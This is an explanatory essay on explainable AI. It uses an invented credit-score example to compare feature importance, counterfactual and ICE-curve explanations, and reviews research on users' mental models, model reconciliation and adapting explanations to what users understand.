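# Fitting AI explanations to users' changing understanding: measures and the case for interactive explanation

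## What AI explanations are and what their users need to know

Explainable AI is a set of methods and interfaces for making an AI system's outputs or workings understandable to people. People need it when they have to act on an output without seeing how the system produced it, as when a bank's model scores a loan applicant or a hospital's model estimates a patient's risk of heart disease. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the American defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) point out that decision-makers could understand simple statistical models such as logistic regression, which estimates a probability from a weighted sum of inputs, and could defend the results to executives, shareholders and regulators. Decision-makers can no longer do either with deep neural networks.

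*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, lists several uses for an explanation: understanding the reasons for an output, checking that a decision rests on valid and unbiased data, finding faults in a model, and judging whether to trust a particular recommendation. Stumpf also recalls the field's original vision of 2016, in which an explanation would cover a decision and the reasoning behind it. It would also increase the knowledge of users with no real background in AI, so that they would trust the system appropriately. In practice, appropriate trust means following the system where it is right and overruling it where it is wrong.

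### End users and developers

The user in that vision is an end user, someone who works with a system's outputs or is affected by them but did not build the system. Loan applicants, loan officers and clinicians are all end users. Their needs differ from those of a developer, who wants to know why a model goes wrong in order to fix it. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) says that clinicians have to weigh a prediction against the clinical evidence, pass it on to colleagues and patients, and step in when the model is wrong.

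*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) makes a finer division into developers, validators, operators and subjects. Subjects are people whose rights and outcomes depend on a model they may never use directly. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) adds regulators and auditors, whose demand for formal documentation can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. These are roles more than fixed groups of people. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews in which people shifted between the viewpoints of different roles, including roles other than their own.

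In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) examined how organisations used AI explanation methods and found that most deployments served machine learning engineers who were debugging a model. Barbu and colleagues cite critics who hold that current medical explanation methods still suit developers better than clinicians. Barbu and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which 63 surgeons and physicians rated explanations in a clinician-friendly format higher for acceptance, trust and usability than the raw charts that data scientists use.

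Problems with explanations often start when one group hands its work to another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe it is a transparent rationale. The decision-makers who receive it want to know other things, such as how the prediction would change under a feasible intervention, or whether the data are reliable in all operating conditions.

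Researchers could have caught this mismatch by testing explanations on people, but they seldom did. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested a human evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) reported a human study. A keyword search will miss some studies, so the true share may be higher, but it is unlikely to be high enough to change the conclusion that such studies are rare.

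Most of these methods produce a one-shot explanation, which the user cannot question or change. In one way this was a step back from the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules. Those systems could put their goals and strategies into words, and some of their builders organised the explanations around users' questions, as Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) note in *Questioning the AI*. This dialogue largely disappeared when machine learning became dominant. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) criticises most of the work of its time for ignoring interaction with the user. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) found that many leading methods were still static, one-off systems that took no account of the user after the initial set-up. They attribute this partly to the lack of a settled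 protocol for evaluating interactive explanations and to the time and money that user studies require. *Behaviour Trees for Creating Conversational Explanation Experiences* (2022) describes the usual result as one explanation method for all users.

### Three explanations of one refusal

An invented example shows what such explanations contain. Suppose a lender scores applicants for credit with this formula:

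score = 50 + 4 × (years of on-time payment − 5) − 5 × |open accounts − 3|

The vertical bars stand for distance regardless of direction. Each further year of on-time payment adds 4 points, and each account above or below three subtracts 5. The lender approves anyone with 40 points or more. An applicant with 3 years of on-time payment and 6 open accounts scores 50 − 8 − 15 = 27, so the lender refuses. A real model would have more inputs and no formula readable at a glance, so the applicant sees only the 27 and whatever explanation comes with it. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) used a realistic version of this setting, a neural network that scored credit card customers on six inputs, and gave participants the same three kinds of explanation described below.

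**Feature importance** shows how much each input contributed to one output, measured against a reference case. For example, a reference applicant with 5 years and 3 accounts scores 50. Replacing the 5 years with the real applicant's 3 lowers the score by 8, and replacing the 3 accounts with 6 lowers it by 15. The explanation is therefore −8 for years and −15 for accounts, which add up to −23, the difference between the real applicant's score of 27 and the reference score of 50. The contributions account for the whole difference, a property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call efficiency and treat as part of what the attribution problem means.

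The order of the replacements makes no difference in this formula, but it does in most models because their inputs interact. Suppose, for this paragraph only, that the lender took a further 6 points off anyone with fewer than five years and more than three accounts. The applicant would then score 21. Replacing the years first would lower the score by 8 points, and then replacing the accounts would lower it by 21. In the opposite order, the accounts would lower it by 15 and the years by 14. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, averages each input's effect over all possible orders and gives −11 for years and −18 for accounts. SHAP is the best-known software package for such calculations.

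The contributions depend on the choice of reference case. Comparing the refused applicant with someone who has 1 year and 6 accounts, and who scores 19, changes the contributions to +8 for years and 0 for accounts, although the applicant, score and refusal are the same. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give an example in which even the coding of the data changes the contributions. With a reference case of all zeros, a man's gender contributes 0 to a prediction if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two models are equivalent. For this reason, analysts often average over many reference cases. An end user who sees only the bars of a chart cannot tell which comparison produced them.

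A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, define it as a statement that a score was returned because certain variables had certain values, and that other values would have produced a different score if everything else had stayed the same. For the refused applicant, one counterfactual is closing three accounts, which would leave three open and give a score of 42, enough for approval. Closing only two would give a score of 37, which is too low.

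Other counterfactuals hold for the same refusal. The applicant could keep all six accounts and pay on time for another three years and three months, or close two accounts and pay on time for another nine months; either route leads to exactly 40. Wachter and colleagues generally prefer small changes, but argue that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the single smallest one, since some circumstances are easier to change than others. They focus on the person affected by a decision, who may want to understand it, contest it or get a better result next time, and none of this requires looking at the model's internal logic.

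An **individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve** plots how one case's output changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. With the applicant's record held at 3 years, the formula gives scores of 32, 37, 42, 37, 32 and 27 for one to six accounts. The curve peaks at 3 accounts, the only number at which the score clears the approval line.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced these plots because the older practice of drawing one average curve for all cases can hide what a model does. They simulated 1,000 cases in which the output rose with a certain input for about half the cases and fell with it for the others. The input seemed hardly to matter in the average curve, although the individual curves showed that it mattered in every case. Individual curves also show when one person's curve applies to another. If the inputs do not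 interact, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. The inputs to the invented score do not interact, so an applicant with 5 years has the same accounts curve, 8 points higher. A single curve does not show whether a model's inputs interact.

### Which questions each kind can answer

Liao and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They drew up a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system and used it in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. The bank covers the system's data, output and performance, along with six other kinds of question: how the system works in general, why it gave this output, why it didn't give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would lead to a different output, and what could change without altering the output. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, matched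 these six kinds to five common explanation methods for a loan task, and no method covered more than three.

For the refused applicant, four questions that Xuan and colleagues put to their participants sort the three kinds of explanation as follows.

| The applicant's question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curve for accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which input counted most? | Accounts (−15), then years (−8) | Not shown | Not shown |
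| Did my six accounts help or hurt? | Hurt, by 15 points against the reference | Not shown | Not shown |
| What happens if I open one more? | Not shown | Not shown | The score falls to 22 |
| What would get me approved? | Not shown | Closing three accounts | Having exactly three accounts |

Some of the gaps are surprising at first. A contribution of −15 for accounts can mean that an applicant has too many accounts or too few. An applicant with a 3-year payment record and no accounts also scores 27, with the same contributions of −8 and −15, but needs to open three accounts. The advice to close three accounts leaves out the payment record, although the short record lowered the applicant's score by 8 points. The accounts curve would look the same for someone with a 3-year record and 3 accounts, for whom accounts contributed nothing, so its shape doesn't show how much accounts contributed in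 a given case.

Liao and colleagues list counterfactuals among the methods that can address "why", while Xuan and colleagues hold that a counterfactual does not show an input's weight or effect. Both can be right, because "why was I refused?" may mean "what about me made the difference?" or "how much did each thing count?", and a counterfactual addresses only the first. Xuan and colleagues also mark ICE curves as sufficient for showing what to change. This is safe for one input at a time, but adding up the gains from two curves works only if the inputs do not interact, and the applicant cannot see whether they do. Users often fail to notice such limits and fill the gaps with guesses.

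Their guesses depend on the picture they already have of how the system works. Researchers call this picture a mental model, and people use it to predict and interpret what the system does. According to *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a proposal for a research workshop, people build their mental models by interacting with the system, and they bring prior knowledge and expectations to it. The refused applicant may at first believe that having many accounts is a sign of good standing, and may then conclude from the −15 that accounts are simply bad.

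One way to address the variety of questions is to offer several explanations at once. An explanation dashboard is a screen where users open different kinds of explanation through tabs or menus. He and colleagues see its appeal in keeping each view simple while making the set more complete than any one view. However, users must work out which view fits their question. Barbu and colleagues consider this a real problem for people without training in machine learning, who often stop asking questions and just look at what is on the screen.

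The applicant who now thinks accounts are bad might close all six and apply again, but the new score would be 27, the same as before. The −15 was correct, and seeing the ICE curve would have prevented the mistake, but the applicant had no reason to look for it and the lender had no sign that anything was wrong. Anyone who designs explanations for such a person has to find out whether the user has understood and whether a different explanation would now help more.

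## What a mental model is and how it changes with use

The refused applicant who closed all six accounts acted on a simple mental model of the lender's score, that accounts are bad. This led to a definite prediction, which was wrong. The idea of a mental model is an old one in psychology. In 1943 Kenneth Craik suggested that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Two books called *Mental Models* followed in 1983. In one, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by picturing possibilities, accepting a conclusion that holds in all of them and dropping it when they find a counterexample. Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited the other, a collection on what people believe about particular parts of the world, from electricity to pocket calculators.

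In a chapter of that collection, *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Donald Norman described watching experienced users work through arithmetic problems aloud on several kinds of calculator. They mixed up the features of different machines and pressed the clear button repeatedly, even on machines that did not need clearing. Norman concluded that most people's understanding of their devices is "surprisingly meager" and full of gaps. They forget details when they haven't used a device for a while, and they are poor at working through their models in their heads. In his view, a mental model need not be technically accurate, but it has to work, and users keep modifying it until it does.

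### A definition and its neighbours

People use mental models to interpret and to predict. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a National Academies report from the late 1980s, emphasises prediction, describing how a user can "run" a mental model to try out actions mentally before choosing one. The report distinguishes this from two simpler kinds of knowledge. Some users memorise a string of commands that prints a file. Others know several methods for a job, such as searching for a word or paging down to it, and a rule for choosing among them. Both kinds of knowledge let users get their work done, but neither explains why a command has the effect it has.

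Mental-model fit is how closely a user's mental model matches the system's actual behavior. *How to Answer Why* (2020) describes it as congruence between the user's model and the actual system, and proposes judging an explanation by how much it improves the fit.

Norman distinguished the user's mental model from the conceptual model, an accurate, consistent and complete account of the system that designers or teachers invent. The credit formula is a conceptual model, and the applicant's belief that "accounts are bad" is a mental model. A researcher who interviews the applicant forms a theory of what the applicant believes, which is distinct from both models and may be mistaken. According to *Cognitive Engineering*, the right conceptual model can turn a confusing task into a simple one, but a designer cannot assume that users share it.

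Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and a user can have it with hardly any mental model. An applicant may trust the score because the bank has a good reputation, without any idea of what goes into the score.

Domain knowledge is knowledge of the world that the system deals with. An experienced loan officer knows a great deal about why borrowers default, but this is different from knowing how the score works. It can even mislead the officer, who may assume that the score accounts for a recent job loss when the formula has no such input. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, saw similar mistakes with a music recommender. All 17 participants at some point assumed it used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a full list of its inputs. One participant read the list several times and then asked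 whether the computer considered the lyrics.

### Knowing how to use a system and knowing how it works

Mental models also differ in depth. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, distinguish functional models from structural ones. A user with a functional model knows how to use a system but not how it works in detail, while a user with a structural model understands in detail how and why it works. A loan officer who knows which two figures to enter, and that 40 points means approval, has a functional model of the credit score. An officer who also knows that the formula subtracts points for having more or fewer than three accounts has a structural model and, unlike the first officer, can explain why an applicant with no accounts got a low score.

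*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) divides understanding differently, into comprehension (knowing that something is so) and enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something). Each can be shallow or deep. Native English speakers who choose correctly between "I go" and "I am going" but cannot state the rule have deep enabledness and shallow comprehension.

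These terms describe what a person can state and what a person can do, whereas "functional" and "structural" describe what the mental model contains. An experienced loan officer might reliably steer applicants towards three accounts without being able to say why. Buschmeier and colleagues think the deepest enabledness also requires some comprehension, because a person in an unfamiliar situation must understand the problem well enough to pick the right tool or ask the right question. They don't recommend deep understanding for everyone, though. People often want a single fact or action, and a long explanation annoys them.

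### How true and how full an explanation should be

A designer who wants to give users a structural model has to decide how much to simplify. In 2013, Kulesza and colleagues borrowed two terms from formal logic to describe this choice. An explanation is sound to the extent that each part is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. In the credit example, "each account above three costs you five points" is sound but far from complete, because it leaves out the payment record and the penalty for having too few accounts. "Every account costs you five points" is unsound. The full formula is both sound and complete, but an equally complete explanation of a neural network would be unreadable.

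The study tested this trade-off on the music recommender. The system chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. Each tree was a series of tests on features such as loudness or tempo. Each participant received one of four versions of the explanation on paper and listened to up to eight recommended songs. After each song, participants said why they thought the system had picked it, and the researchers scored their correct and incorrect statements.

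| Version | How it explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Participants' mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | A sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four best scores |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitated the vote | 10 | No | Mostly among the lowest |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the real trees | 5 | No | Among the worst |
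| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-best average |

Completeness seemed to help, although the researchers had expected the medium version to do best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Participants who saw one of the two most complete versions named an average of 5.5 song features correctly and 4.6 wrongly, compared with 4.3 and 6.3 for the rest. Soundness alone did not produce a similar improvement. People who saw the real trees concentrated on them and expressed about twice as many questions and doubts as the others (7.0 per person compared with 3.3).

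Simplification also seemed to reduce some people's trust in the explanations. The three lowest trust ratings came from people who saw the one-feature rule, although their group had the second-best mental models. One of them could not see why the explanation kept mentioning loudness. With only four or five people per version, individual differences could have produced much of this pattern, but it still gives grounds to doubt the common practice of explaining a recommendation with a single simple reason.

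### What people learn from use and from teaching

Norman expected people to improve their models by using a system, but whether they do depends on what they can see while using it. In a 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues had 62 people use an internet radio service at home over five days. Listeners could steer it by rating songs or adding guidelines such as "strongly prefer garage rock". Everyone had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and 30 randomly chosen participants had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it classed two artists as similar and where it got the words describing them. On the first and last days, participants answered six questions about which action would best achieve a given aim.

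The group that learned how the system worked understood it better on both days, and neither group's average changed significantly in between. But after five days of use, the other 32 people were more confident that they had described the system accurately. Their certainty rose from 4.5 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, close to the first group's 5.3.

The songs a radio service plays give listeners little evidence of how it works. A bad song may mean either that the listener has misunderstood the system or that the catalogue is too small, which some participants complained about. Kulesza and colleagues contrast their result with research on gesture recognition, where repeated use did teach people the basics of how a system worked. A likely reason is that someone who makes a gesture finds out at once whether the system recognised it.

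A failed prediction can also prompt people to learn, if they notice it and can find out what went wrong. In the 2013 study, Kulesza and colleagues describe a method called Surprise-Explain-Reward that uses this in spreadsheets. The software shows an odd test value to make the user curious, then explains the benefit of checking the formula. The user's reward for paying attention is fewer errors. The credit applicant was surprised when the score stayed at 27 after closing every account, but received no explanation.

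The practical benefits of better understanding in the radio study were modest. Neither the extra teaching nor people's level of understanding at the end predicted their satisfaction with the playlists. People whose understanding improved more found adjusting the radio more worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7% of the variation in answers. Among people who had the extra teaching, those who improved more also made more adjustments (a correlation of 0.39), but there was no such relation among the others. The researchers think that improving an already sound mental model helped people steer the radio. These are correlations, however, so adjusting the radio may instead have improved people's understanding.

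### Why a wrong model lasts

People often explain away evidence against their mental model. In earlier research that the 2013 study cites, office workers used a system that predicted whether a colleague was free to talk. When the system's behaviour contradicted their idea of how it worked, they often tried to fit the new evidence into the old idea.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) uses the term "knowledge shields" for arguments that let learners keep an oversimplified understanding. The applicant whose score stayed at 27 might reasonably guess that the bank had not yet registered the closures, and keep believing that "accounts are bad". If the score still hasn't moved a month later, the applicant might conclude that the bank holds old accounts against people. Mueller and colleagues note that beliefs, including wrong ones, support one another and so resist change. Correcting one may therefore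 not be enough.

The order of events matters too. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes two habits that make first impressions last. People anchor on their early assumptions, and then they tend to collect evidence that supports those assumptions, although contrary evidence would teach them more.

To see how this affects users of AI, the researchers built a system that searched cooking videos for actions and objects, such as someone cutting a carrot. Students used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. Four of the rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it recognised badly. Half the students saw the system's strengths first, and half saw its weaknesses first. About half of each group also saw explanations, which showed the relevant video segments, what the system had detected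 in them and how confident it was. The analysis covered 110 students in four groups of 26 to 29.

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules than those who saw its weaknesses first. The researchers attribute this to over-reliance. However, students who saw the weaknesses first underestimated how well the system recognised the things it was good at. Both effects were fairly small, with order accounting for about 6% of the variation in each. There was no such difference in students' estimates for things the system recognised badly. This may be because finding its misses would have meant looking through many videos that it had marked as not matching.

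The explanations did not remove the effect of order or reduce mistakes, though students who had them needed fewer searches per rule. The explanations also did not help students predict whether the system would match a given video frame to a search. Students were right 60% of the time with or without explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. Those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions. They may have overestimated how well they understood the system, an illusion that psychologists have also found in other subjects.

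Nourani and colleagues suggest a guided introduction that starts mainly with a system's strengths but includes some errors and explains why they happen. They did not test this, but their results do show that if a designer doesn't choose the first few examples, part of the user's mental model is left to chance.

### When more understanding goes with less checking

A recent experiment with a language model gives some reason for caution about teaching people how a system works before they start, even if use teaches little and first impressions last. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a job application letter with one. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute video that also covered how it produced its suggestions. Everyone then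 had up to 20 minutes to write. The researchers put spelling or grammar mistakes in two of every five suggestions to see whether people would catch them.

The longer video improved understanding. Its viewers correctly answered an average of 6.1 of seven questions about the assistant, against 5.2 for the others. But they accepted more faulty suggestions, about 1.1 per hundred words compared with 0.6, and their finished letters contained more language errors. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for, accepted or edited suggestions, and raters found their letters equally relevant, clear and appropriate in tone. Viewers of the longer video rated the assistant as easier to use, 4.4 against 3.9 out of five, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

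Rismani and colleagues offer overtrust as one possible interpretation, in which people who felt they understood the assistant relied on it too much. The evidence for this is weak. The comparison of accepted mistakes was exploratory, and a pilot with eight people had found the opposite result, with mistakes in 22% of the suggestions that the short-video group accepted and 11% in the other group. In the main experiment, only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, against 67% of the rest. When the researchers adjusted for native language, the difference in accepted mistakes was no longer significant (p = 0.073).

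The extra teaching may also have failed to help for a simpler reason. The longer video covered how a language model generates suggestions and how the assistant filters them, and neither helps much with spotting a wrong verb ending. Knowing that two suggestions in five contained a mistake would probably have been more useful. A user can have a good structural model of a system and still lack the knowledge that the task requires.

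### Two hard cases

Suppose a loan officer predicts credit scores by starting at 65, subtracting five points for each account, and adjusting for the payment record. This rule is wrong, because the lender's penalty depends on how far the number of accounts is from three, not on the number itself. But her rule gives exactly the right score for all her clients, because they each have three accounts or more. For the refused applicant, who has a 3-year record and six accounts, it gives 65 − 30 − 8 = 27.

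By the definition of fit, the officer's mental model is excellent for the clients she sees. Norman would probably not have objected to it. He called his calculator users' excessive clearing a sensible simplification, since it worked on every machine and saved them from remembering which ones needed it. But the officer's rule fails for a client with a 3-year record and one account. She predicts 52 points and an approval, while the formula gives 32 and a refusal. Researchers who report fit therefore have to state which cases it covers, because a test that uses only familiar cases can't reveal that a rule like hers is wrong. Even when her predictions are correct, the rule gives her the wrong reason for them, which matters if a client asks why a score was low.

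The second hard case is a system that changes. Suppose the lender updates its formula so that the best number of accounts is five instead of three. The refused applicant has already learned the old target and closed three accounts to reach 42 points. Under the new formula the score is 50 − 8 − 10 = 32. Keeping all six accounts would have given 37, which is still too low but closer. The applicant's mental model was accurate before the update and is now wrong, even though it hasn't changed. Fit depends on the version of the system as well as the person, so a measurement taken before an update may not hold after it.

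Rismani and colleagues consider this a general problem with AI writing assistants, because updates and retraining change them so quickly that it is hard to say what a correct mental model of one would be. They recommend continuing help, such as short explanations of particular outputs and signs of uncertainty, over a single lesson at the start, though their experiment did not test this. Users who have long had good experiences with the old version may need this help most, because those experiences can act like the favourable first impression in the cooking study. Structural knowledge may be more useful after an update than it appeared to be in the letter-writing task. An applicant who knows that the score depends on distance from a target has only one new number to learn, while someone who has memorised which applicants succeed has to start again.

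## The argument that explanations must follow the user's understanding

Mental models differ from person to person and change with use, teaching and each new explanation, so many researchers conclude that explanations should change as these models do.

1. Whether something explains depends on what the receiver already knows and wants.
2. Receivers differ, and each of them changes, partly because of earlier explanations.
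3. So no fixed explanation suits every user at every stage.
4. A system can learn the user's state well enough, and at an acceptable cost, to choose a better explanation.
5. Therefore explanations should adapt to the user.

The argument starts from the claim in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluating explanations, that being an explanation "is not a property of statements, it is an interaction". Telling a refused applicant that each account above three takes off five points explains the refusal if they thought accounts didn't matter, but tells them nothing new if they already knew the rule. The user's goals matter too. A loan officer who wants to know what to do when the system is wrong gets little from a breakdown of one applicant's points.

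The first three steps would hold even for a user who only listened. Interaction enters at the fourth, because a user's questions, predictions and reactions are evidence of what that user believes. But a bank could also get such evidence from people's job titles, or from a short test before the first explanation. The argument therefore supports dialogue only where dialogue reveals more than these simpler methods do. Identifying the user's beliefs is also not enough, since the system must still work out which explanation would help.

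### Explanation as a set of corrections

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) formalized the idea for automated planning, in which software finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Earlier planners mostly justified a plan using their own model of the task, so the justification was little use to a person with a different model.

In model reconciliation, both the system's model and the user's model are sets of statements. An explanation is a set of edits to the user's model. Each edit must bring the user's model closer to the system's by adding a statement that the system's model contains or removing one that it lacks. The explanation is complete if the system's decision follows from the edited model M. If the decision is a plan π, this means that no plan has a lower cost than π in M. Formally, C(π, M) = C*(M), where C(π, M) is the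 cost of π in M and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The minimal explanation is the complete one with the fewest edits.

The 2017 definition also allows partial explanations, which make the user see the plan as closer to the best one. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) counts an update as an explanation only if it is complete.

In a later survey, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, point out that the approach does not depend on how one writes the models down. It can therefore be tried on the credit score, with the lender's rule as four statements:

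- An applicant with five years of on-time payment and three accounts scores 50.
- Each year above or below five adds or subtracts 4 points.
- Each account above three subtracts 5 points.
- Each account below three subtracts 5 points.

Three users look at the refused applicant, who has a 3-year record, six accounts and a score of 27. User A thinks the number of accounts doesn't affect the score. User B thinks every account adds 5 points, and User C knows the rule.

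| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 8 + 15 = 57 | 50 − 8 − 15 = 27 |
| Expected decision | Approval | Approval | Refusal |
| Minimal explanation | Add "each account above three subtracts 5" | Remove "each account above three adds 5" and add "each account above three subtracts 5" | None |
| Number of edits | 1 | 2 | 0 |

B needs both edits, because dropping the false belief alone would lower B's expectation only to 42, and B would still expect an approval. Both edits can be stated in one plain sentence, "Extra accounts subtract points instead of adding them."

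The explanation given to A leaves out the penalty for having too few accounts, because that penalty played no part in this refusal. A will still expect 42 points for someone with a 3-year record and no accounts, whose real score is 27. A minimal explanation corrects the user's view of one decision but may leave the rest of their mental model unchanged.

How much a minimal explanation can leave out depends on the task. In the 2017 paper's computer tests, the models for a planetary rover differed in ten places, and one or two edits were enough to explain a plan. In a delivery task with five differences, the minimal explanation needed four or five edits. Finding a minimal explanation could also be slow. For one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences between the models and nearly two hours with ten.

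### Where the formal version falls short

The loan officer who starts at 65 and subtracts five points per account also predicts 27 for this applicant. Under the definition, she needs no explanation, even though her rule fails for clients with fewer than three accounts. If she learned the correct starting figure, 50, and changed nothing else, her prediction would become less accurate, at 50 − 30 − 8 = 12.

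Chakraborti and colleagues illustrated a related weakness with a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. Tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A person who knows none of this sees the robot tuck its arm before carrying a block and thinks the step is unnecessary. The minimal explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the person later learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan looks wrong again, since it contains no separate crouch. This problem doesn't arise with the longer explanation that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. The researchers call such an explanation monotonic, meaning that it still holds whatever else the person learns about the system. For users who will see many decisions, it is better to aim for monotonic explanations than for short ones.

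*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanations generally need the optimal plan. Requiring one also creates a difficulty in hybrid systems, which combine continuous change with sudden switches, because no algorithm can find the optimal plan in every case.

The definition also assumes that users can work out what follows from what they know, which the 2020 survey treats as a separate problem. Someone who knows every line of the credit rule but gets the arithmetic wrong needs a worked calculation rather than another statement about the rule. The survey adds that one decision can have several minimal explanations and that users value them differently, so the explanation with the fewest edits may not be the most useful.

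People do explain in roughly this way when they can see what the other person believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked participants to explain a robot's routes through a disaster site to a teammate with an outdated map. Each participant explained 12 routes by marking changes on the teammate's map. The 12 people who were free to choose what to mark mostly marked every difference. Another 10, who were asked to use as little information as possible, mostly gave minimal explanations. Participants were more convinced that the map changes were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. However, they could see the teammate's map, and nobody can see an applicant's beliefs that directly.

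### Finding out what the user believes

The 2017 paper assumed that the system knows the user's model, though it acknowledged that in practice the system would have to learn it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because it would be a burden for users to state everything they believe. Users may also not know that their model differs from the robot's. For example, they may not know that the robot doesn't recognise a certain object, and so have no reason to mention it.

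One answer is to keep several guesses about the user and revise them during the conversation. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, describe a method called Persona that assigns a probability to each model the user might hold. When a statement comes up, the method divides the probability that the user attaches to it among the models consistent with the statement, and divides the remainder among the other models. Within each group, the models' new probabilities are in proportion to their previous ones.

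Suppose a lender's software starts with equal probabilities that a new user is like A, B or C. The software tells the user that extra accounts lower the score, and the user thinks this is 20% likely to be true. The claim fits only C's model, so C's probability becomes 0.2, and A and B get 0.4 each. The user then argues, with 90% confidence, that extra accounts raise the score. This fits only B's model, so B rises to 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is split between A (0.067) and C (0.033). After these two exchanges, the software has good reason to choose B's explanation. The full method also allows for people's tendency to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with settings fitted to each person.

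Tang and colleagues tried this on dialogues from 184 people who debated with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose a counterargument from three options and ranked four views of the venue. Persona tracked their beliefs better than earlier methods of the same kind. This supports the claim that software can learn what people believe, at least when it asks them for this many ratings and there are few possible beliefs. The comparison did not test whether better estimates lead to better explanations.

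Mistakes in such estimates are inevitable, and some do more harm than others. If the lender's software mistakes B for C, it explains nothing and B goes on expecting 57 points. If it mistakes C for B, C loses a few seconds hearing something familiar. A careful designer would therefore assume too little knowledge rather than too much, even though this makes explanations longer.

### Choosing the next explanation from test answers

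A more direct way to learn what users understand is to test them between explanations. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, did this and described the whole process as reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which software learns which actions bring the most reward. The action here is the next explanation. The software chooses it on the basis of the user's latest test answers and satisfaction ratings, and the reward is the user's score on the next test. A rule for choosing is called a policy, and the value of an explanation under a given policy is:

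value = expected score on the next test + γ × expected value of the explanation after that

The number γ sets how much later scores count. Yeung and colleagues set it to zero, so an explanation got no credit for preparing the user for a later one. They also wrote the policies by hand and left learning them with software to future research.

Their AI system was a neural network that told apart two similar handwritten Japanese characters with 85% accuracy. The researchers introduced the characters as moon and sun symbols so that people would not draw on knowledge of Japanese. The three online experiments had 488 participants, including some who completed only part. Participants saw five explanations in turn. After each one, they predicted the network's answers for the same 12 images and were not told whether their predictions were right. The images formed four groups of three, according to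 whether the network answered "yes" or "no" and whether that answer was correct. The next explanation covered the group in which the participant had predicted the fewest answers correctly.

The explanations were either prototypes, which are typical images from a group, or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. One experiment used only prototypes and another only saliency maps. In the third, the software also chose between the two types, using whichever the participant had found more satisfying so far. Each experiment had a comparison group for whom the software chose at random from the same explanations.

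Choosing explanations by participants' test answers gave higher average scores than choosing them at random in the experiment with prototypes and in the one with both prototypes and saliency maps. Scores kept rising over the five rounds in the experiment with both types, but levelled off in the other two. The policy made no visible difference for saliency maps alone. If people learn little from a type of explanation, better timing can't make it useful. Scores also varied widely between participants, and Yeung and colleagues conclude only that such policies may help.

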